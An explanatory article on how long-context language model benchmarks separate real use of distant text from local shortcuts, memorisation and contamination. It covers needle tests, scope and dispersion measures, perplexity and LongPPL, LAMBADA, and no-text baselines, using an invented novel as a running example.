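# How benchmarks test whether language models use distant context or local shortcuts

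## What does it mean for a score to depend on distant text?

A long-context benchmark gives a language model a long text, such as a novel, a set of court filings or a code repository, and asks questions about it. The score is usually the percentage of right answers. A right answer does not show where the information came from, because the model may have seen the text in training, or the last few pages may state the answer. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than people tend to assume that the model can use information from anywhere in the text. To address this, benchmark designers make other versions of the same test, with something removed, moved or changed, and compare the scores.

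Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, one token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A model's context is the text it receives before it answers, and its context window is the upper limit on that text plus the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, separate from what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. At 3.5 characters per token, a novel of 600,000 characters is roughly 171,000 tokens, so five would fit. But the model may not use all five well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

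### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The best-known way to test a model's use of long context is to hide a statement in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. Kamradt (2023) published code for this test, *Needle In A Haystack*, which places a random statement (the needle) at many positions in texts (the haystack) of many lengths. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the first results as grids of text length by needle position. The grid for OpenAI's GPT-4 covered 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 positions. GPT-4's recall began to decline in the longer texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1's recall, measured on a finer grid that went up to 200,000 tokens, fell steadily as the text got longer.

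Those failures are from 2023. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), OpenAI later reported 100% recall for GPT-4.1 with the needle anywhere in a million tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* observes that near-perfect needle scores have led people to assume that models perform equally well on all long-context tasks. The needle format is still in use, and variants of it make up eight of the thirteen tasks in RULER, a synthetic test suite used in *You don't need long context* (2026).

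In one well-known needle test, which *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reproduces, the needle is a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nine of its ten words also occur in the needle. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) points out that the haystack in the original settings consisted of irrelevant documents that nobody could confuse with the needle. The needle also stands out by its "clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage". So the model has to use distant text, but only to find one sentence that matches the question almost word for word.

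### Length, distance and spread

The distinctions are easier to see in an invented example, a novel of 32 chapters and 171,000 tokens. In chapter 2, a printing press topples over in a workshop. Pell, an apprentice, loses the tip of a finger, and Garrow, the foreman, is left with a limp. In chapter 30, an unnamed man burns the harbourmaster's ledgers at night, and the narrator mentions only that one of his fingers is too short. A question after the last page asks who burned the ledgers, with Pell, Garrow, Acland and Finch as the options. The right answer is Pell, but working it out requires both scenes, because chapter 30 doesn't name the man and chapter 2 doesn't mention the ledgers.

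The input is 171,000 tokens long whatever the question, but the distance to the evidence depends on what is asked. Suppose each scene takes up 300 tokens, with the workshop scene starting at token 8,000 and the fire at token 158,000. The question at the end then comes about 13,000 tokens after the fire and 163,000 after the workshop scene, and the two scenes are about 150,000 tokens apart. If the question were about the last sentence of the book, the distance would be almost zero. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) classifies cases by this distance in one experiment, which inserts a six-digit number into ordinary text and asks for it at the end. A case counts as short-context if the number is within the final 32 tokens and as long-context otherwise, however much text comes before.

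Distance in tokens does not measure how hard the evidence is to find. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) proposed describing long-context tasks by their scope and dispersion. Scope is the minimum amount of information the task requires. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find. Between otherwise similar tasks, dispersion is higher when the information is more obscured, when more irrelevant text separates its parts, or when fewer places in the document repeat it.

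Goldman and colleagues illustrated scope and dispersion with the Wikipedia entry for New York City. A question about the city's population is low on both, since one easily found snippet answers it. Counting the syllables in the entry requires every word, so scope is at its maximum, but dispersion stays low because nothing is hard to find. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy requires at least two separate passages, which raises dispersion somewhat. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage is high on both. Needle tests are low on both, and Goldman and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks of the time badly under-represented tasks high on both. They placed those benchmarks on the axes by their own judgement, and they conceded that "difficulty" and "quantity of information" are vague until defined for a particular family of tasks.

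These terms have been useful for labelling benchmarks honestly, even if they are vague. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which tests search in legal documents full of cross-references, rates its own data on both axes, dispersion and scope. The data qualifies as long-context by dispersion but not by scope, and trivially by input size. Even the dispersion comes with a reservation, because a simple pattern-matching program could find many of the cross-references. *LongBench Pro* (2026) uses a coarser label, marking each task "full" if the answer requires joining distant parts of the document and "partial" if it rests mainly on local passages.

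A later attempt put numbers on the idea. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, start from the passages that count as evidence. Let L be the length of the document, S the number of evidence tokens, and H the distance from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last. Then

Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is the fraction of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. For the novel, S is 600 and H is 150,300, which gives a scope of 0.35% and a dispersion of 149,700 / 170,400, or about 0.88. A third measure, reasoning depth, counts the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Here it is two, because the model must look up the injuries and the arsonist's hand before it can match them.

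The formula captures only one of the three things that Goldman and colleagues meant by dispersion. It ignores how hard the relevant information is to recognize, so two obvious needles at opposite ends of a text would score 1, while a single passage written in roundabout language would score 0. It also ignores repetition. If chapter 31 summarized the plot, the question would be much easier, but the novel would still score 0.88 as long as the annotators had marked only the two original scenes.

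Even so, measuring how widely the evidence is dispersed adds information that length alone does not provide. Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, in which the evidence made up a median of 0.66% of the text, and tested four models on them. Within a task, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of text length was associated with a loss of 2.01 points where the evidence was widely dispersed and 1.13 points where it was localised. The paper's abstract calls the decline on dispersed evidence "sharp", a strong description of a two-point loss, though the comparison spans only the middle half of each task's text lengths. The comparison is also observational, so questions with dispersed evidence may differ from the others in ways that the regression did not include.

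### Ways to be right without the evidence

From here on, distant evidence means text that is needed to answer the question and lies far from the question or from other needed text. In the novel, the workshop scene is far from both. A local shortcut is a cue in the question or in a small part of the input that leads to the right answer without the distant evidence. There are at least four ways a model could choose Pell without using either scene.

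If the novel or a plot summary of it was in the training data, the model may be able to identify who burned the ledgers without being given any of the book. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains test material or the text that material is about.

The options could give the answer away. For example, the question writer might describe one candidate as "Pell, the apprentice with the injured hand" and list the others only by surname. If a model has learned that test writers take more care over the right option, it would do well on such questions without the book.

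A recap can also give away the answer. In chapter 31, a magistrate announces that Pell burned the ledgers. A model that relies on this announcement has good grounds for its answer, so the flaw is in the test. Its designers presented it as requiring information from two scenes 150,000 tokens apart, but one sentence near the end is enough to answer the question.

Last, a model might find the answer by matching words. Chapter 12 contains the remark that Pell had always hated the harbourmaster and his ledgers. A model that looks for the sentence most similar to the question and returns the nearest name will answer Pell and be right by luck.

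### Control, robustness and adversarial conditions

All four routes produce the same right answer in the full-input condition, the normal test in which the model sees the whole text, so designers change the test to tell the routes apart.

A control condition removes some information, or isolates it, to measure the score without that information or with it alone. For the novel, the simplest control gives the model the question and options without the book; the resulting score is the no-text baseline. Another control replaces the workshop scene with 300 tokens of harmless description. The evidence-only condition supplies only the two scenes from the book, so a model that fails there has a problem with reasoning, not search. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) uses several such controls on questions about long online discussions. One version of the test shows the model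 only the four answer options, another only the question, and another only the part of the thread that the question's author marked as evidence.

A robustness condition changes the test in a way that should not affect the right answer or the score. For example, it might rename every character consistently in the text and the options, or reorder the options.

An adversarial condition is designed so that a model relying on a particular shortcut will answer wrongly. To detect word-matching, a designer could add a sentence to chapter 29 in which Garrow jokes about who might have burned the harbourmaster's ledgers. This sentence is a distractor, which resembles the evidence but does not support the answer it suggests. To detect reliance on memory, the designer could make a counterfactual edit, a small change to the evidence that changes the right answer. If Garrow loses the fingertip in chapter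 2 and Pell gets the limp, the right answer becomes Garrow, but a model relying on the published plot will still answer Pell. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) applies a similar idea to needle tests, with a setting in which one of the inserted facts conflicts with common knowledge.

Whether a change to the text is a control or a robustness condition depends on the question. Liu and colleagues shuffle the comments in a discussion while keeping every one of them. For a question about how an argument developed, this destroys needed information, so it serves as a control. Shuffling a pile of unrelated reports should make no difference, so it would be a robustness condition.

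The table shows the scores expected from each route over many questions like the one about the ledgers. Each row assumes a model that uses only one route and guesses when that route fails. "High" means close to the normal score, "chance" means about 25% with four options, and "low" means below chance, which happens because the shortcut leads to one specific wrong answer.

| Route to the answer | Question and options only | Workshop scene replaced | Characters renamed | Distractor naming Garrow | Injuries swapped, recap removed |
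|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scenes | Chance | Chance | High | High | High |
| Memory of the book | High | High | Chance | High | Low |
| Wording of the options | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Later recap | Chance | High | High | High | Chance |
| Matching word | Chance | High | High | Low | Low |

No single column separates all five rows. If a model scores at chance without the text, memory and option wording are not the main explanation for its score with the text. But this check can't distinguish a model that relies on the recap from one that connects the two scenes, because both would pass it. Replacing the workshop scene is more informative, since it should lower the score only of the model that uses that scene.

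Real models mix these routes, so their scores fall in between. A model that remembers the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, with a 25% chance of being right each time, would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%, without reading the text. Memory can also be more flexible than the table shows, since a model may recognise a famous plot even when the names are changed.

### A working definition

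The last column of the table comes closest to measuring whether a score depends on distant text. A score does so if changing that text, with all else fixed, changes the answers as it should. Let T be the original text and T′ the text with a distant passage edited so that the right answer changes. Let a(T) be the right answer and f(T) the model's answer. The model follows the distant text on a given question if f(T) = a(T) and f(T′) = a(T′). The share of questions that meet both conditions measures how far the score depends on the edited passages. Blind guessing among four options would meet both only 6.25% of the time.

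"As it should" means that when an edit changes the right answer, the model switches to the new one. This is much less likely to happen by accident than a mere change in output. If someone deletes chapter 2 and the model then declines to answer, or picks Finch, it could be reacting to a damaged book. The model should also keep its answer after an edit that doesn't affect the right answer, such as moving the workshop accident from a Tuesday to a Thursday.

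Keeping all else fixed is harder than it sounds. Deleting a scene shortens the input and shifts everything after it, so replacing the scene with one of equal length makes a cleaner comparison. Recaps are a bigger problem. If the designer swaps the injuries in chapter 2 but the magistrate in chapter 31 still blames Pell, the novel contradicts itself and the question no longer has a clear right answer. For this reason, the version in the table with swapped injuries also omits the recap.

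By this definition, an ordinary needle test does depend on distant text. If we change the sandwich in the needle to a bowl of soup, a competent model will report soup, however far back the needle is. But a benchmark can depend heavily on distant text and still be very easy. The question about the novel is harder because its evidence is split between two scenes, and neither resembles the question closely enough to reveal the answer.

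The definition also concerns only behaviour. One model might connect the short finger with Pell while processing chapter 30, and another might make the connection only when it reaches the question. Both meet the definition if their answers change to match the edits. So does a system that searches the novel with a separate tool and passes two pages to a model with a small context window. Score patterns can narrow down how a model may have reached its answers, but finding out what it computed takes other methods, such as examining the activity inside the network.

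## How much of a text can be predicted from its last few words?

For years, many developers of long-context models relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token of a text. Measuring it takes less work than editing passages and checking whether the answers follow, because it requires no questions or annotators and any long document will do. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* that many developers had claimed windows of 32,000, 128,000 or even millions of tokens because their models reached a low perplexity on long inputs. But perplexity is a poor test of whether a model uses distant text, because the words just before a token usually give most of what is needed to predict it.

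At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all n tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

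Loss is measured in nats. Lowering the loss on a token by 1 nat means multiplying its probability by about 2.72, for example from 20% to 54%. Suppose distant text lowers the loss by 1 nat on 2% of the tokens and has no effect on the rest. The average loss then falls by 0.02 nats, which multiplies perplexity by exp(−0.02), or about 0.98, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 9.8. A second model could get the same improvement without using distant text by raising the probability of every correct token by 2%, perhaps because it predicts grammar slightly better, so perplexity alone would not distinguish the two models.

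For the novel about the burned ledgers, connecting the two scenes barely changes the perplexity. Suppose the last word of the book names Pell as the culprit. A model that has connected the scenes might be nearly certain of the name, while one that guesses among four characters gives it a probability of 25%. The difference is about log 4, or 1.39 nats, on one token out of 171,000, which would lower a perplexity of 10 to 9.99992. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* warns that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information, even where it stays low with a million tokens of input.

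### LAMBADA

A benchmark can avoid the averaging problem by testing only words that people cannot guess from the nearest sentence. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) built one in *The LAMBADA dataset*. They had examined CBT, an earlier collection of book excerpts that also asked for a missing word. When annotators could guess the word from the whole excerpt, they could often guess it from the last sentence too, and in about a fifth of cases they could not guess it at all.

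LAMBADA consists of short passages from unpublished novels, and the task is to supply the last word. The first filter removed a passage as too easy if any of four simple language models gave its last word a probability of at least 0.00175. One person then read the whole passage and guessed the word, and if the guess was right, a second person did the same. If both were right, up to ten others tried to guess the word from the final sentence alone, with three guesses each, and a single correct guess disqualified the passage. About one candidate in 25 passed, which left 10,022 passages.

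In one passage, a woman tells a man that she has already focused and that he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the ____. The missing word, "camera", is easy to guess after reading about the shutter but almost impossible to guess from the last sentence alone.

The filter lowered scores sharply. Paperno and colleagues also tested their models on unfiltered passages in the same format from the same novels. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, correctly guessed 21.9% of the last words in these passages but none in LAMBADA. No language model scored above 0.1% on LAMBADA. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, since nearly half of the answers are names.

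The first filter caused part of that collapse. It discarded passages that simple language models found easy, so similar models were bound to do badly, as Paperno and colleagues acknowledge. The human filter also favored passages in which the answer has already appeared. These make up more than 80% of the surviving passages but fewer than 15% of the candidates, so a model can do well if it is good at choosing which earlier word to repeat. Success on LAMBADA shows that a model can use the previous four or five sentences, which was uncertain in 2016. But the passages average only 75 tokens, so the later studies would count nearly all of them entirely as short context.

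### Shuffling the distant text

A researcher can also corrupt the earlier text and measure how much worse the predictions get. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, using an LSTM and two standard datasets, Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). They trained the model normally and altered the context only at test time.

A language model given only the last 150 tokens on Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on WikiText-2, came within 1% of its full-context perplexity. These figures are averages over all words. Tokens beyond the last 50 didn't help it predict frequent words, but it needed more than 200 to predict infrequent ones.

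Khandelwal and colleagues next gave the model 300 tokens of context and changed the order of the words. Shuffling within a 20-token window raised the loss a lot if the window was right before the target word and very little if it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back did not change the loss. To check whether the model was ignoring that text, they replaced it with a random passage of the same length from the training data, and the loss rose. So beyond about 50 tokens, the model still benefited from which words had occurred but not from their order. Khandelwal and colleagues describe what the model retains from that distance as a rough sense of topic.

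The model was not trained on shuffled text, so where shuffling raises the loss, some of the increase could come from the unfamiliar input. This objection is weak beyond 50 tokens, where shuffling made no difference, because unfamiliar input would have raised the loss.

LSTMs must compress everything they have read into a fixed-size summary, so it is unsurprising that their memory fades. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, can access each earlier token directly. But Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) found in *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* that perplexity rose only slightly when transformers had access to just the last 8 or 16 tokens instead of 512.

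Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, repeated the perturbation experiments with longer inputs. They mainly tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that accepts 8,192 tokens and then had the best perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They measured its predictions for 220,000 tokens, each near the end of a long input.

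Sun and colleagues found that the Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens of earlier text had minimal effect as long as the most recent 2,000 stayed intact, and shuffling lowered perplexity very slightly. The model did better than a version that could attend only to nearby text at each layer, but by roughly the same margin at every context length. Much of its record score therefore came from better use of nearby text, although it was promoted for its use of distant text.

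Perplexity did keep falling all the way to 8,000 tokens of context for the roughly 22,000 of 220,000 tokens that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens after the previous chapter heading. When the researchers changed that heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" rose by more than 10 nats, which means that its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. This prediction clearly depended on distant text, even though removing 6,000 tokens of context barely changed the model's overall perplexity.

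The model made limited use of distant context. Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the upcoming passage into the earlier text, but the copy stopped helping the model's predictions when it was more than 2,000 tokens away. In another test, the model had to identify the true continuation of a book among six 128-token candidates by giving it the lowest perplexity. Extending the context beyond 2,000 tokens didn't improve its performance either.

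These numbers come from very old models, and the 2,000-token plateau does not hold for language models in general. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three later long-context models and found that perplexity fell consistently as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. The older work's method still applies, as does its warning that an average can stay flat while particular predictions change completely.

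### Minimal context length

*Short-Context Dominance* measures how little text a model needs to predict the next token. It defines a token's minimal context length as the smallest number of immediately preceding tokens with which the model ranks the actual next token first and gives it a probability at least 20 percentage points higher than the runner-up's. Suppose the next token is "Pell". With the last 32 tokens, a model gives "Pell" 35% and "Garrow" 30%, so it ranks the right token first, but the gap of 5 points is too small. If the last 96 tokens are the shortest context that meets both conditions, with "Pell" at 60% and "Garrow" at 15%, the minimal context length is 96.

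The experiment tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B) on long government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For each collection, the researchers took 100 documents and sampled 100 positions from each, keeping only positions where the model was correct and confident with the full context. They then gave the model only the last 32 tokens, adding 64 more at a time until it was again correct and confident. For 75–80% of the positions, the last 96 tokens were enough. The same skew toward short contexts appeared in seven other languages, in computer code, and in mathematical and medical text.

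The figure of 96 partly reflects the step size. On long documents, the search tried 32 and then 96, so a token recorded at 96 may need only 40. If anything, this slightly strengthens the case for short context.

The filter matters more because a minimal context length exists only for tokens that the model predicts well, a limitation noted in the paper's appendix. The excluded positions include words that nobody could predict, but they may also include words that depended on distant context the model failed to use. Suppose that 60% of positions pass the filter and that 78% of those need at most 96 tokens of context. Then 47% of all positions are known to need only short context, and the share would be 87% if every excluded position did too. The 75–80% result applies only to successful predictions, and the share for text as a whole could be well above or below that range.

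Using small models adds uncertainty, and the error could go in either direction. A stronger model might use distant text to correctly predict some tokens that these three miss, and each of those tokens would be counted as having a long minimal context. It might also need fewer words to predict the easy tokens confidently. The distribution looked much the same for Llama models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is somewhat reassuring, though today's leading models are far more capable. The documents were also short, and the analysis stopped at 7,000 tokens, so it could not have found a link like the one between the workshop and the fire, which are 150,000 tokens apart.

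There is also a difference between text that a model could do without and text that has no influence on it. The minimal context length looks only at the winning token. A second measure in *Short-Context Dominance* requires the model's whole set of next-token probabilities to come close to what it would be with the full context. For LLaMA-3, this stricter requirement cut the share of short-context cases by about half or more:

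| Text | Context allowed | Right token, confidently predicted | Whole distribution close to full-context version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | Last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | Last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

So earlier text often shifts the probabilities without changing which token the model ranks first. This helps explain how it can affect a large share of predictions but decide only a few. In almost all the settings that *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* examined, doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens, and more tokens improved than got worse. That count includes improvements of any size, and a model can easily give slightly more probability to a token it already ranked first.

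### Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text

If a few tokens carry most of the evidence about long-range use, perplexity can be computed on those tokens alone. Fang and colleagues first tested this idea on LongEval, in which the model receives a long list of labelled lines and must report the number stored under one label. The expected answer is a full sentence, but only the number depends on the list. As prompts grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of a model called CLEX-7B fell from 82% to 24%, and its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59. Perplexity on the rest of the sentence barely changed, from 2.22 to 2.24, so it would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

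Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so something has to pick out the tokens that matter. Fang and colleagues gave this job to a second model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. It predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from roughly the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

log P(token | full text) − log P(token | recent text) > 2

log P(token | full text) > −2

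The first condition requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires the token's probability with the full text to exceed 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then. A token that goes from 5% to 60% qualifies. One that goes from 0.1% to 5% fails the second condition despite a fiftyfold rise, and one that goes from 30% to 90% fails the first. The resulting score, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on only the key tokens, given the full text.

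They applied this to 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure would have a correlation close to −1 with those scores, since low perplexity should go with high benchmark scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on repeated word sequences | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
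| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The middle row tests a simpler explanation, that LongPPL just finds phrases that occurred earlier in the document. Scoring only those phrases works much worse. The second condition was also essential, since the correlation almost disappeared without it.

These correlations are impressive, but the detailed results list only nine models, none of them large by current standards. The wider evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track long-context ability, but it also credits later work, including LongPPL, with making perplexity a useful indicator again.

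Training usually gives every token equal weight, as perplexity does. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suggest that this may be one reason models struggle with long contexts. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that distant text made easier to predict. After 200 steps, the model's accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% under ordinary training. On LongBench, which has more varied tasks, the gain was only 1.3 points.

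*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applies LongPPL to government reports. It adds a rule to skip documents with fewer than 10 key tokens, because their scores were unstable and occasionally extremely large.

The more serious weakness is that LongPPL relies on a model to pick the key tokens. In the novel whose last word is "Pell", if the picking model can't connect the short finger with the workshop accident, it may give the name a probability of 10% even when it has the whole book. That is below the cutoff of 13.5%, so the name does not count as a key token, and the score does not reflect whether a tested model made the connection. LongPPL can therefore compare models only on dependencies that the picking model can use.

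The effect is clearest when each model picks the tokens it is scored on. When Fang and colleagues had nine models do this, the scores ranged from 1.64 to 1.92, compared with 2.08 to 3.70 when Qwen2-72B picked the tokens for all of them. Seven of the nine scores were between 1.64 and 1.68. Each model had in effect left out the tokens it couldn't predict.

Using a separate model as the picker avoids this extreme, but the choice of picker still affects the ranking. With Qwen2-72B as the picker, Mistral-7B came third of the nine models and Qwen2-7B sixth. With Mistral Large 2, Qwen2-7B rose to second and Mistral-7B fell to sixth. A simple bias towards the picker's own model family would have produced the opposite pattern, so the cause must be something else. Comparing rankings from several pickers would expose this instability, but it would not reveal a dependency that all the pickers miss.

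The high correlations don't rule out such gaps either. LongEval is a lookup task, and most of RULER is needle tests. A picking model that detects repeated names and numbers but misses every subtler connection could still produce a score that correlates strongly with results on both benchmarks.

People could select the test items instead, as they did for LAMBADA, and they would at least have different blind spots. But LAMBADA cost an average of $1.24 per finished item with passages of 75 tokens. Items from a novel would cost far more, because someone would have to read the book to judge whether a word in chapter 30 depends on chapter 2.

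## Can the questions be answered without the text, and how much does the text add?

Question-answering benchmarks avoid perplexity's averaging problem because their designers choose what the model has to find. But a model may not need the text to answer, so designers also ask the same questions without it.

### What to remove

The usual no-text baseline keeps the question and the answer options, so a high score could come from memory, general knowledge that rules out some options, or their wording. Removing more of the input helps separate these explanations.

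A designer can show the model only the answer options. Knowing the plot helps little without the question, so a high score suggests that the correct options stand out, perhaps because they tend to be longer or more precise.

Showing a model only the question removes any hints in the answer options but keeps those in the question. Someone who has not read the novel about the burned ledgers could easily guess "a missing finger" when asked "What injury to his hand gave away the man who burned the ledgers?"

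To detect contamination, the designer can give the model the title in place of the text. If the model does better with the title and the question than with the question alone, it has probably learned about that particular book. Adding the title makes little difference when the wording of the question gives away the answer. The comparison works best if the designer also replaces the characters' names, since a distinctive name can identify a novel as well as its title can. Some benchmarks instead change keywords in the text so that a memorised answer becomes wrong.

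These scores mean little until we compare them with chance. Random guessing gets 25% with four options and 50% on yes/no questions. But if option C is right 30% of the time, a model can score 30% by always picking C. On open questions, guessing usually scores near zero, but it scores higher when the answer is a small number or one of two people named in the question.

The earlier calculation for a model that remembers some answers and guesses the rest also works in reverse. If the model scores s on questions with m options, the share k of answers that it knows is

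k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A no-text score of 40% with four options therefore corresponds to knowing the answers to 20% of the questions.

Scores on small benchmarks also need some allowance for lucky guesses. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. With four options per question, guessing would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of cases, so a score of 28% without the text would be no evidence of contamination, while 35% would be. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% with the text, four points above the human baseline. The text added about 33 points if the model would have scored 25% without it, but only about 18 if it would have scored 40%.

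### Novels that models have read about

Novels are a hard case because training data often contains both the books and discussions of them. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 103 novels (77 in English and 26 in Chinese) and tried to remove every question that models could answer from memory.

DeepSeek-R1 generated 11,584 questions and answers from sections of each novel's encyclopedia entry and related passages from the book. The researchers checked the answers by web search and dropped questions on obscure details. They then gave each remaining question, with the novel's title but not its text, to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and deleted it if any of the four answered correctly. This last filter accounted for most of the losses and left 1,124 questions.

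Du and colleagues then tested a larger group of models on the surviving questions, again with only the title. Scores ranged from 3.8% to 11.7%. Models with a window of a million tokens could also take the test with the whole novel:

| Model | Title and question | Full novel | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4% | 79.6% | 69.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 72.1% | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.2% | 72.5% | 67.3 |
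| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8% | 49.6% | 45.8 |

Most of these models' correct answers clearly came from the books. The baseline was low but above zero, even for the models used to filter the questions. Those models had failed every question that was kept, but they scored between 4.0% and 10.4% when retested.

A likely reason is that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose each of the four models has a 30% chance of recalling an answer. If their attempts are independent, all four fail on 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of such questions, which then pass the filter. On a retest, each model would get 30% of them right. With five attempts per model, fewer than one in a thousand would pass. Some of the remaining correct answers may also be lucky guesses. One of the generated questions asks how many children Dr. Holmes has in *Mrs. Dalloway*, and a model that guesses a small number will sometimes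 be right.

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that knows the book will have its correct answer marked wrong, so the question survives. If 1% of the questions entering the filter had wrong reference answers, and all of these survived along with 10% of the sound ones, they would make up about 9% of the final benchmark. Du and colleagues checked 100 of their final questions by hand and found 95 to be fully correct, so a model that reads perfectly might score only about 95%.

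The difference between the two scores can also understate how much the text adds when some novels don't fit in a model's context window. OpenAI's o1 scored 11.7% with the title and 14.5% with the novel, but most of the questions were about novels too long for its 200,000-token window, and each of those questions counted as a failure. On questions about novels that did fit, o1 scored 51.7%. Even that score understates how well it read the novels, because 31% of its answers broke the formatting rules.

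All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may have memorized more of the novels, and the questions are now public, so a low baseline from 2025 cannot be assumed to hold for a model released in 2026. The no-text test has to be rerun for each new model, but it takes little compute because the prompts are only a few lines long.

### Papers too recent to remember

Another approach is to use text that didn't exist when the models were trained. *SCALAR* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) takes papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removes a citation from each. The model receives the paper and four works from its reference list, and must choose the one that belongs in the gap. Random guessing would score 25%. Most inputs contain 60,000 to 80,000 tokens. This requires no human annotators, so the designers can make a new edition from each year's papers.

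To see whether models had memorised the older papers, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o the text of a paper up to the missing citation, had them write the next 20 tokens, and counted how often the cited author's name appeared. Both models produced the name much more often for papers from the 2022 conference than for those from 2025.

This fits memorisation, but it could also be because newer papers cite newer work, which the training data covers less. A model could follow a mention of the language model BERT with the name of its first author, Devlin, even if the paper it is completing was not in its training data. Authors submitted their papers for ICLR 2024 in the autumn of 2023, before the training data of either model ended, so only the 2025 papers were mostly too recent to be included.

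The multiple-choice scores show no consistent sign of memory. If models relied heavily on memory, they should do better on the 2024 papers than on the 2025 ones. Of ten reasoning models and settings, none did better on the medium-difficulty questions about the 2024 papers, but nine did on the hard ones. Each difficulty level has only 100 questions per year, so one year's questions may simply have been harder than the other's.

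GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 96%, while two doctoral students who tried 30 of the questions got 93% and 87%. Phi-3-Medium averaged 14%, well below chance, largely because it often didn't answer in the required format. A model tested without the text can also score below chance because of formatting errors, or because it declines to answer. A low score for either reason doesn't show that the questions are hard to guess, so the prompt should tell the model to choose an option even without the text.

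Using recent text helps prevent models from answering from memory, but they can still take other shortcuts. At the easy level, the sentence with the gap names the method, such as BERT, and the title of the right candidate often contains the same name. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the section with the gap and the title and abstract of each candidate. It scored 86% on easy questions and 58% on hard ones, compared with 80% and 50% when it had the full text of all the papers. With 50 questions per setting, these differences could be due to chance, but the results show no benefit from the rest of the text. A model can therefore do well on papers it has never seen while using very little of their text.

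### How much of the evidence's benefit survives

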